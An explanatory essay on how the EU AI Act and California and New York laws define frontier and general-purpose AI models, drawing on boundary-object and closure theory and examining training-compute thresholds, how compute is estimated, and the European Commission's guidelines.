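# How laws define frontier and general-purpose AI models, and what fixing the terms gained and cost

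## Loose terms, shared use and the idea of closure

"Frontier AI", "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" are overlapping names for large AI models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Researchers, companies and governments used these names in policy debates well before any law defined them. Since 2024 the European Union, California and New York have enacted laws that put duties on the developers of some of these models, and the drafters of each law had to specify which models it covered.

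A law needs a more exact definition of frontier AI than a conference talk does, because a company needs to know whether it must file a report and a regulator needs to know whether it may demand one. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a late-2023 literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a statutory definition sets both the scope of a law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. When legislators leave a term undefined, courts in many jurisdictions use its ordinary meaning, but that may differ from what specialists had in mind, and "frontier AI" hardly had an ordinary meaning in 2023.

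The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. ChatGPT, which had no single intended purpose, appeared in late 2022, when EU lawmakers were halfway through their work on the Act. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a set of histories of legal AI definitions, the EU institutions were still debating how to fit general-purpose models into the Act at the last minute. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) notes that several definitions were already in circulation around the Act at the start of 2023, all meant to separate systems with a fixed purpose from those without one.

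### What the terms meant in 2023

In 2023, Nick Moës and Frank Ryan of The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, reviewed 28 academic and policy definitions and found that they had not converged, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The definitions conflated foundation models (trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks), generative AI (which produces text, images and the like) and general-purpose AI systems.

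Some of that disagreement may be harmless. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes definitions that help engineers build AI from those that help scholars study its effects and those that help governments regulate it, and these need not share one wording. In legislation, though, the choice of term changes who has to comply. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), Moës and Ryan's blueprint for the EU, estimated that more than 400 providers offered generative AI systems, while about ten offered cutting-edge general-purpose models. A drafter who wrote "generative AI systems" but meant those cutting-edge models would have regulated about forty times as many providers as intended.

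The meaning of "frontier" also shifted. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, found neutral uses from around 2018, several in Chinese news reports, where it meant little more than leading-edge research. In July 2023 a group of researchers linked the term to danger, and by September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

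The Institute for Law & AI collected six definitions of "frontier model" from this period, and they do not all use the same measure. Two use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One of these gives 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold. The other includes any model within a factor of ten of OpenAI's GPT-4, which it sets at more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one-fiftieth of the first threshold.

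Other definitions compare a model with its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in July 2023, defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, that covers no existing model, since none can exceed the most advanced. The British government's wording, which *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) adopts, avoids this problem with "match or exceed". In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues instead based their definition on potential harm, describing a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety".

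Suppose a developer in 2023 had trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matched the best on the market and could not seriously harm anyone. It would have counted as a frontier model under the GPT-4 standard and the British definition, but not under the 10^26 threshold, the Forum's definition or the danger test.

"Foundation model" was not a much more precise term for drafters to use. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticized it because people now applied it to any model trained on a subjectively large dataset, and suggested that "general purpose" might serve regulators better. But, as Schwab and colleagues note, a model can be general without being among the best, because generality concerns the range of tasks it can do and "frontier" concerns its standing relative to other models. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers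 and more than 80 regulatory, standards and technical documents, and found no clear, consistent definition of even the plainer terms "AI model" and "AI system".

### Boundary objects

A study of a natural history museum gave sociologists an explanation for how people who meant such different things could still hold meetings, found an industry body and set up a government taskforce under one name.

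Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. The museum depended on its director, a wealthy patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers, who cared about different things. A trapper saw a dead animal as something to sell, while the director, Joseph Grinnell, saw it as evidence about how species adapt to their surroundings, provided it came with a record of where and when it was caught. They could trade specimens without either adopting the other's view. Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things that are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, yet stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. They also counted field notes and maps as boundary objects.

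The museum relied on standardised methods as well as flexibility. Grinnell set procedures for collectors to follow when preserving and labelling what they caught, and Star and Griesemer gave these methods as much weight as the boundary objects. A statutory definition looks more like Grinnell's procedures than like a boundary object such as the specimen.

As the concept became popular, Star came to think that people were using it too freely, and she responded in 2010 with an article titled *This Is Not a Boundary Object*. The abstract of its French version, *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, lists three components of the original idea: interpretive flexibility, which means that different groups give the same thing different meanings; a set of working arrangements that the object serves; and movement back and forth between a loose common version and the tighter versions that each group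 makes for itself. Star complained that most later writers had concentrated on the first. Ambiguity alone therefore does not make a word a boundary object.

"Frontier AI" in 2023 meets that stricter test fairly well, at least among the people around the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park that November. They meant different things by the phrase, and each group kept a tighter definition of its own. The working arrangements are the weak point, since a two-day summit and a taskforce were far more limited than a museum that ran for decades. Not everyone accepted the phrase as neutral, either. Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on responsible innovation whom Making Science Public quotes, objected that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and described "frontier AI" as the industry's own coinage. (Another researcher questioned whether OpenAI had coined it.) The case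 for "general-purpose AI" is weaker still, because the fights over that term took place mostly inside a legislature that already intended to fix its meaning.

In a passage that the publishing scholar Samuel Moore reproduces, Star also wrote that people, "often administrators or regulatory agencies", try over time to control the back-and-forth between the loose and tight versions and to make the two equivalent. Legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany set out to do roughly this.

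### Interpretive flexibility and closure

The concept of boundary objects explains how people cooperate while they disagree. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, examines how disagreements end. Its best-known case is the bicycle.

In the 1870s and 1880s the leading design was the high-wheeler, or penny-farthing. Athletic young men prized it because it was fast and a little frightening, while women and older riders saw a machine that threw people over the handlebars. Pinch and Bijker argued that these groups had different problems for a bicycle to solve, and so were in effect judging different machines. Calling the low, chain-driven safety bicycle better therefore does not by itself explain its later triumph, because the groups disagreed about what counted as better.

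The dispute ended in what Pinch and Bijker called closure, when one meaning prevails and the others drop out of use. They described two ways this can happen. In the first, rhetorical closure, the relevant groups come to see the problem as solved, whether or not it has been. Their example is an advertisement for a lower-built bicycle called the Facile, which promised "almost absolute safety". In the second, somebody redefines the problem. The air-filled tyre began as a remedy for vibration, but many cyclists thought it ugly and a nuisance, and racing cyclists had little interest in vibration. Then riders on air tyres started to win races, and the tyre came to be seen as a solution to the problem of speed, to which its opponents had no reply.

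A compute threshold, which applies a legal category to models trained with more than a stated number of operations, somewhat resembles the air tyre. People disagreed about which models were dangerous or advanced. A threshold replaces that question with how much computation went into training, which can be answered with a number. It is much less clear whether this resolves the original disagreement.

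Closure in this sense can be reversed. In the 1890s people saw the motor car as a clean alternative to the horse, but by the 1960s new groups regarded it as a source of pollution. The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that the approach focuses on the groups that take part in a controversy and neglects people who are affected by the outcome but had no say in it. The objection also applies to legislation, where those with the means to comment on a draft definition are often the companies it would cover.

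### How a statute closes a question

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they clearly cover some cases but competent speakers would hesitate over others. His stock example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car may or may not be one, and reading the rule more closely will not settle the question. Hart attributed this uncertainty to the fact that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. He also warned that if a legislature fixes a word's meaning in advance to avoid the uncertainty, the rule will sometimes cover cases that the legislature would have wanted to leave out.

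A numerical threshold reduces the room for dispute but doesn't remove it. 3 × 10^26 operations is clearly above a threshold of 10^26, but people can still disagree about which operations to count, for instance when one company trains a model and another trains it further.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow drew a sharper distinction between the two, based on when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the limit is set before anyone drives, whereas a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and are harder for people to predict. Rules are therefore more worthwhile where the same situation comes up often, because the legislature does the work once for many cases.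 Kaplow also cautioned that critics who fault rules for being over-inclusive (catching cases that the purpose does not require) or under-inclusive (missing cases that it does) tend to compare a crude rule with a subtle standard, although a legislature can write a subtle rule if it is willing to do the extra work.

Frontier AI fits his scheme awkwardly. Perhaps ten developers work at the cutting edge, so the situation seldom arises, which favours a standard. But each commits large sums to a training run and would like to know beforehand whether the law will apply to the resulting model, which favours a rule. The Institute for Law & AI sets out criteria from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who says a legal definition should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible, and neither over- nor under-inclusive. The Institute adds that these aims can conflict.

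Two older cases show how a fixed legal term can stop serving its purpose. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" as one that reached 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary hardware improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space on less than a full orbit. The Institute for Law & AI calls this problem governance misspecification, in which a legal term serves as a proxy, a measurable or nameable stand-in for the real concern, and then stops matching that concern.

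Closure by statute therefore differs from closure among cyclists. Pinch and Bijker estimated that the safety bicycle took nineteen years to settle, from 1879 to 1898, whereas a legislature settles a definition on the day of enactment. The definition binds even developers who think it foolish. The legislature can later amend it by an ordinary vote, which nobody could do with the safety bicycle. The definition has force only within the legislature's territory, so different jurisdictions can adopt contradictory ones, although Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) notes that lawmakers reuse definitions heavily. People also remain free to use the losing meanings in conversation, research and marketing. A statute can make one meaning prevail within its territory, but whether the others drop out of use, which is the second half of what Pinch and Bijker meant by closure, depends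 on what people do afterwards.

In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of boundary objects to the EU AI Act. They argue that some legal uncertainty is useful because it leaves companies, regulators and standards bodies room to work out what abstract requirements mean in practice, and they warn that premature closure would cut that learning short. The argument is persuasive for duties such as testing and risk management, but weaker for definitions of scope, since a company that does not know whether a law covers it may never begin to learn from complying.

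The laws came in this order:

- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, on the first of the month according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide to compliance drawn up under the Act.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047.
- September 2025: Newsom signs a successor, SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act.
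- March 2026: New York amends the RAISE Act.

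## Training compute as a legal test

The EU AI Act, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all use training compute to help decide which models they cover. Training a model means feeding it data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for data centres, would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it ran at full speed for a week. At that rate, it would need about a thousand years to reach the EU Act's threshold of 10^25 operations and about ten thousand years to reach the American laws' threshold of 10^26.

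### Two ways to estimate it

Developers can estimate the total from the design of the model or from the hardware they used.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So, roughly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

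Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long text to each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes that computation and puts the total at 4.06 × 10^25, so the short formula was about 6% too low.

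The hardware method multiplies four things:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It usually falls between 20% and 60%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) give the example of a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, whose peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that comes to 370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 6.6 × 10^23 operations (the Commission rounds it down to 6.5). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of the same chips. At 40% utilisation, they would have passed the EU threshold after about 18 days and reached 3.8 × 10^25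 operations after about 68.

The two methods can disagree for several reasons. Utilisation is often a guess, and a developer who assumes 30% when the truth is 60% will get half the true figure. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so using the wrong figure from the data sheet also causes a twofold error. The hardware method also counts any work the chips did that had nothing to do with training. The formula gives too high a result if someone counts all of a model's parameters when the model uses only some of them for each token, as many now do.

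Among 23 models with enough public information to use both methods, the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore want developers to report both estimates, and would use their geometric mean to decide whether a model is over the threshold. The European Commission lets developers choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. That margin hardly matters for Llama 3.1 405B, but a developer who reports 8 × 10^24 operations could be within it and have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

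### Does compute track what legislators care about?

A count of training operations is useful in law only as a proxy for the harm a model could do. The argument for using it rests mainly on scaling laws, which relate the compute used to train a model to how well it predicts the next token. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs went with lower prediction error. Legislators, however, worry about whether a model can help someone break into a power station, which prediction error does not directly measure. Compute gives a rough idea of a model's average score over many tasks, but it is a poor guide to the model's score on any particular one.

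The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that even the rough relationship between training compute and capability was breaking down. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM, a model about 22 times its size. On a public leaderboard, more and more large models were losing to the best small one. Hooker attributed this to better data and training techniques, and concluded that nobody could predict what a model would be able to do at a given level of compute.

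These examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameters, not compute. A small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. The European Commission lists one model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 operations to train, and another with 3.8 billion that took only 7.5 × 10^22. Hooker's newer models also benefited from techniques that the older ones lacked. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article from the GPT-4 era, argues that although small models sometimes beat large ones, the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If a law is meant to cover the leading models, it matters little that a new model can beat an older one trained with more compute. It matters much more if the law is meant to cover every model above some fixed level of ability, since better techniques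 keep lowering the compute needed to reach that level.

Hooker's other objection, that capability is not the same as risk, is harder to answer. She noted that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but these problems already appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. In mid-2024 no deployed model met the American threshold. She saw the thresholds as precautionary policy based on a belief about future models.

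Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, but say that Hooker misjudged what a threshold is for. They think it should be a first filter that picks out models for a closer look, and that the precautions a developer has to take should then depend on tests of the model itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly argue that estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for a decision but are too unreliable, that capability tests are a better guide than compute but come later, and that compute is a "very imperfect proxy for risk" that anyone can measure early.

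The filter argument deals well with models that are caught unnecessarily, as long as being caught places little burden on their developers. Hyperdimensional's newsletter article *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* similarly considers a threshold fine for getting four leading companies to talk to the US government about their safety plans, but probably ineffective as the basis for rules that impose real costs. The EU threshold goes beyond prompting talks, because it also triggers duties to reduce risks and secure the model.

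The argument is weak for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them more closely. Erben and colleagues answer Hooker by noting that the Commission can also designate a model below 10^25. A law that relies on compute alone does not allow this.

### Early, checkable and tied to cost

Supporters also argue that compute is a practical test because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas a capability test needs at least a partly trained model. In the last few weeks before a large run, a company has normally settled the design and reserved the chips, so it knows fairly well how much compute it will use. Estimating in advance works less well when training has no clear end. Some developers keep updating a model for months or do a lot of further training on an old one, so the total gradually approaches the threshold without any single decision to cross it.

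Outsiders can in principle check the figure too. For billing, cloud companies already record which chips a customer used and for how long, and they can share this without revealing how the model works. But some developers own their data centres, so there may be no separate cloud company to ask. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that regulators still relied on the developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Chips that securely meter their own use would need 18 months to four years of development, and about four more years to become widespread.

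Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's two estimates and treating a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That margin is as large as the gap between the EU and American thresholds. They acknowledge that a developer who wanted to cheat could make both estimates too low. The prospect of outside verification is therefore a reason to expect that compute could become a good legal test, but the test largely doesn't work that way yet.

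The last practical argument is that compute tracks cost, so a threshold spares small companies and universities. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million. But a dollar buys roughly 1.35 times as much computation each year, and at that rate the cost would fall below $3 million within three years. A fixed threshold will therefore gradually cover organisations that its drafters meant to exempt. A threshold in dollars would avoid some of this, but drafters would have to decide, for example, whether to count salaries and failed experiments.

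### What "cumulative" compute includes

The EU Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used for training. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says this covers activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Synthetic data is text that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, has written. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training on selected examples.

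Hooker warned that a threshold without detailed rules for counting compute would encourage developers to game it. Experts who have proposed such rules disagree. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, arguing that scaling laws describe that phase and that later phases usually added only about 1% to the total. A year later, Heim co-authored the Joint Research Centre study, which recommends counting later phases as well. Erben and colleagues say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

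They propose to count a computation if it directly adjusts the parameters of the final model, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The second condition covers reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and changes accordingly. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go by playing against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation.

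The study and the European Commission differ mainly on synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate it if other models could reuse the data, because it then resembles an ordinary dataset. They also doubt that anyone could count this compute reliably, because a developer may generate a hundred answers and keep one, or use text from other companies' models whose compute is secret. The Commission stayed closer to the recital. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible.

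| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Leave out if other models could reuse it | Count, including rejected samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Leave out if other models could reuse it | Leave out |
| Experiments whose results the developer discards | Leave out | Leave out |
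| Training a "teacher" model that the new model learns from | Leave out | Leave out |

Both approaches have odd results. Under the Commission's rule, the same text adds to a model's compute total if the developer keeps it private but not if anyone can download it. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together used less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. Yet DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its reasoning, gained much of that ability in a phase that took about 20% of its compute.

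There is agreement on the number 10^25 but not on what it measures. The Commission can narrow the differences with guidance, but it expects to revise its list of exclusions as the technology changes.

### Gains that the count misses

The Joint Research Centre study argues that compute is the best proxy available before deployment, but also reports that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. More of a model's ability now comes from what happens after pre-training. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, further training raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% as much compute as the original run.

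Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold. With such improvements, it could perform like an unimproved model trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, while its official total would barely change. This comparison somewhat overstates the smaller model's relative performance, since developers of large models use the same techniques. Even so, counting fine-tuning compute does not solve the problem, because these methods are valuable for using so little compute.

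Developers can also use more compute when a model answers a question. The model may write a long chain of reasoning, or produce many answers and select the best. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, by the rule of two operations per parameter per token. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning therefore takes about 8 × 10^15 operations, and a hundred such attempts take about 8 × 10^17. None of this counts as training compute, though it can determine whether the model's answer is right.

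The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as summarised in Xavier's *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), found substantial recent gains from post-training and from compute used to answer prompts, especially in mathematics, software engineering and scientific reasoning. Xavier concludes that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete. That seems right. Very large training runs still identify companies that are probably near the frontier, but they are a less reliable way to rank those companies' models or to show that a model below the threshold is harmless.

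Erben and colleagues would leave out compute used for answering, because it depends on how people use the model after its release. They would count it if the developer uses the same techniques to produce training material that depends on the model's current state. The exclusion is sensible, but the legal total then omits the compute behind one of the main ways in which models now improve.

### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

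The US compute threshold entered federal policy as a placeholder. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define which models would be subject to new reporting requirements and to update the definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set a definition, the requirements would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

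The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. That is a thousandth of the general threshold, and roughly the compute that the Commission's examples give for a language model with one or two billion parameters. The separate threshold suggests that the drafters did not think compute measured danger equally well in every field. They used the subject of the training data as an additional proxy, apparently assuming that a small specialised model could be as worrying as a huge general one.

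Another threshold applied to clusters of linked machines that could perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in a little under 12 days, so the two figures are reasonably consistent, but this does not explain why 10^26 was the right place to start. One of the 2023 definitions of "frontier model" that the Institute for Law & AI collected also uses 10^26 as an example.

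President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) confirmed in a letter to Congress that March. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export-control policy, used the order's figure of 10^26 to identify "controlled models". California and New York later wrote the same figure into statute.

The purpose of the EU's 10^25 threshold is slightly clearer. Erben and colleagues infer that the drafters probably chose it to catch models as capable as the most advanced ones of the time, but they agree with Hooker that neither number has a clear scientific justification. Training compute for leading models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, it would rise from the lower threshold to the higher one in about 20 months, so the choice between them was partly a choice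 about how soon the law should begin to apply.

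## General-purpose and systemic-risk models in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts large models into two categories: general-purpose AI models, and a subset of these called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or systemic-risk models. Providers are the companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market under their own name. They must document how they built the model, inform the firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers of free and open-source models can skip most of the documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions.

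Neither definition contains a number. The Commission set a threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models in non-binding guidance. The threshold of 10^25 for systemic-risk models appears elsewhere in the Act, but only as a presumption that a provider may contest.

### Article 3(63), clause by clause

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as a type of "AI model", a narrower term than "AI system". ChatGPT, for example, was a system built around a model such as GPT-4, with a chat window and filters added. The Act defines "AI system" but not "AI model", so its definition of a general-purpose model depends on a term for which Sun and colleagues found no clear, consistent meaning.

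The definition then refers to training on a large amount of data using "self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting one part of the data from another, as a language model does when it predicts the next token. The words "including where" introduce this as an example, so a developer who trains a model in some other way can still be covered.

The central requirement is "significant generality", which means the model must be "capable" of doing many "distinct tasks" competently. The Act does not specify how much generality is significant, how good a competent performance is, or how different two tasks must be to count as distinct, so translation into French and translation into German could count as one task or two. Because the definition depends on what a model is capable of, a provider that sells a general-purpose model only for writing advertisements is still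 selling a general-purpose model. The Commission's 2021 draft had instead sorted systems by their intended purpose.

The definition applies whether the provider offers the model as a download or lets customers send requests to its own servers. To qualify, a model must be one that other firms can build into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This is much of the reason for regulating models at all, because a firm that builds a product on someone else's model needs to know what the model can and cannot do.

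The final clause excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The hard cases discussed later include how far this exclusion covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Article 3(63) is a standard in Kaplow's terms. It directly describes the property legislators cared about, which avoids the risk of choosing the wrong proxy, but a company reading it could not be sure whether its model was covered.

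### The Commission's test for generality

The Commission's answer came in July 2025, in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the same document that contains its rules for counting compute. The Commission decided that it could not draw up a precise list of capabilities and tasks, because general-purpose models and their uses vary so much. It also wanted a test that was simple to check, since many companies would have to apply it to themselves. It therefore adopted an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

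- developers used more than 10^23 operations to train the model; and
- the model can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

Computer code counts as text. For this test, the Commission counts only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, a narrower total than the cumulative one it uses for the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Its case for images and video is weaker. It concedes that such models usually have fewer uses, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of picture. This makes them flexible, but it is debatable whether drawing a cat and drawing a bridge are "distinct tasks".

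The criterion can misclassify models in either direction, and the Commission allows for both errors. In exceptional cases, a model that meets the criterion is not a general-purpose model because it lacks generality, and a model that doesn't meet it is one because it is general and competent. The table summarizes the guidelines' ten examples.

| Example | Operations | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose model? |
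|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on a broad range of internet text | 10^24 | Yes | Likely |
| Text model that does few tasks competently | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcription | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Music from prompts that include the lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Increasing the resolution of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
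| Filling in missing parts of images | 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chess or video games | 10^24 | No | No |
| Weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No | No |

The transcription model is the clearest case of the Act's wording prevailing over the compute threshold. It produces text and took ten times the threshold to train, so it passes both parts of the test. But if it can only transcribe speech competently, the Commission does not regard it as a general-purpose model.

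The two image-editing examples fit the criterion less neatly, because it refers to generating images from text, and a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image. The Commission treats such a model as meeting the criterion anyway, then excludes it for being too narrow. The model would be excluded either way, but it should be clear whether the examples meet a test that is meant to be simple to check.

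A bigger gap is that the Commission gives no example of a model below 10^23 FLOP that falls inside the definition, although six of its ten examples meet the criterion and still fall outside. A company with a small, capable model therefore knows that an exception exists but has little idea what would trigger it.

### Does 10^23 match a billion parameters?

The Commission did not pick 10^23 out of the air. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision. According to the European Commission, 10^23 operations is roughly what developers typically use to train a model of that size on a lot of data. The rule of six operations per parameter per token makes it possible to check this:

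10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

A model with one billion parameters would thus need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. That is slightly more text than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 400 times as large. The smaller model would need roughly 17,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama. The Commission's link between one billion parameters and the threshold holds only if developers train very small models on as much text as very large ones.

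The Commission based its figure on eight widely used models, which it does not name. The compute figures below are calculated from the Commission's inputs, and some differ slightly from its rounded figures.

| Model | Parameters | Training data or chip time | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion tokens | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | 200,000 hours on A100 chips | 1.1 × 10^23 |
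| C (language) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D (language) | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion tokens | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F (language) | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G (language) | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| H (language) | 1 billion | 370,000 hours on H100 chips | 6.6 × 10^23 |

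The median is about 1.6 × 10^23, so the Commission has the right order of magnitude. But the compute threshold and recital 98 give different results for two of the eight models that the Commission used to connect them. Model A has the most parameters but is the only one below the compute threshold. Under recital 98 it looks like a general-purpose model, provided 3.3 trillion tokens is "a large amount of data". Model C exceeds the compute threshold but has too few parameters for the recital.

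The two estimates based on chip time are also unreliable. For Model B, the Commission assumed that the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed. At 45%, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below the 10^23 threshold. For Model H, a total of 6.6 × 10^23 would imply about 110 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the table. The chips probably ran well below half speed or spent part of their time on other work. This uncertainty matters little for an indicative criterion, since a provider near the threshold can argue about what its model does, but it would matter if companies or officials came to treat 10^23 as the definition.

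### From 10^22 to 10^23

The Commission proposed a compute threshold of 10^22 in its April 2025 consultation draft. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, also records that in the draft, enough compute and the ability to generate text or images created a rebuttable presumption that a model was general-purpose. In the final version, they only indicate that it is.

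The Commission changed the number because it had removed several of the draft's reference models, according to a footnote in the guidelines. Academic groups and non-profits had trained these models purely for research, using fewer than 10^23 operations, and the Commission decided that they were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope".

This reason concerns who trained the models rather than what they could do. It is also slightly circular, because the Commission removed models it did not want to cover from the sample it used to find where general-purpose models begin. The Act has another way to spare researchers, since its duties fall on those who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity. Raising the threshold also spares small companies. A firm that trains a one-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10^22 operations, which is just over the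 draft threshold but far below the final one.

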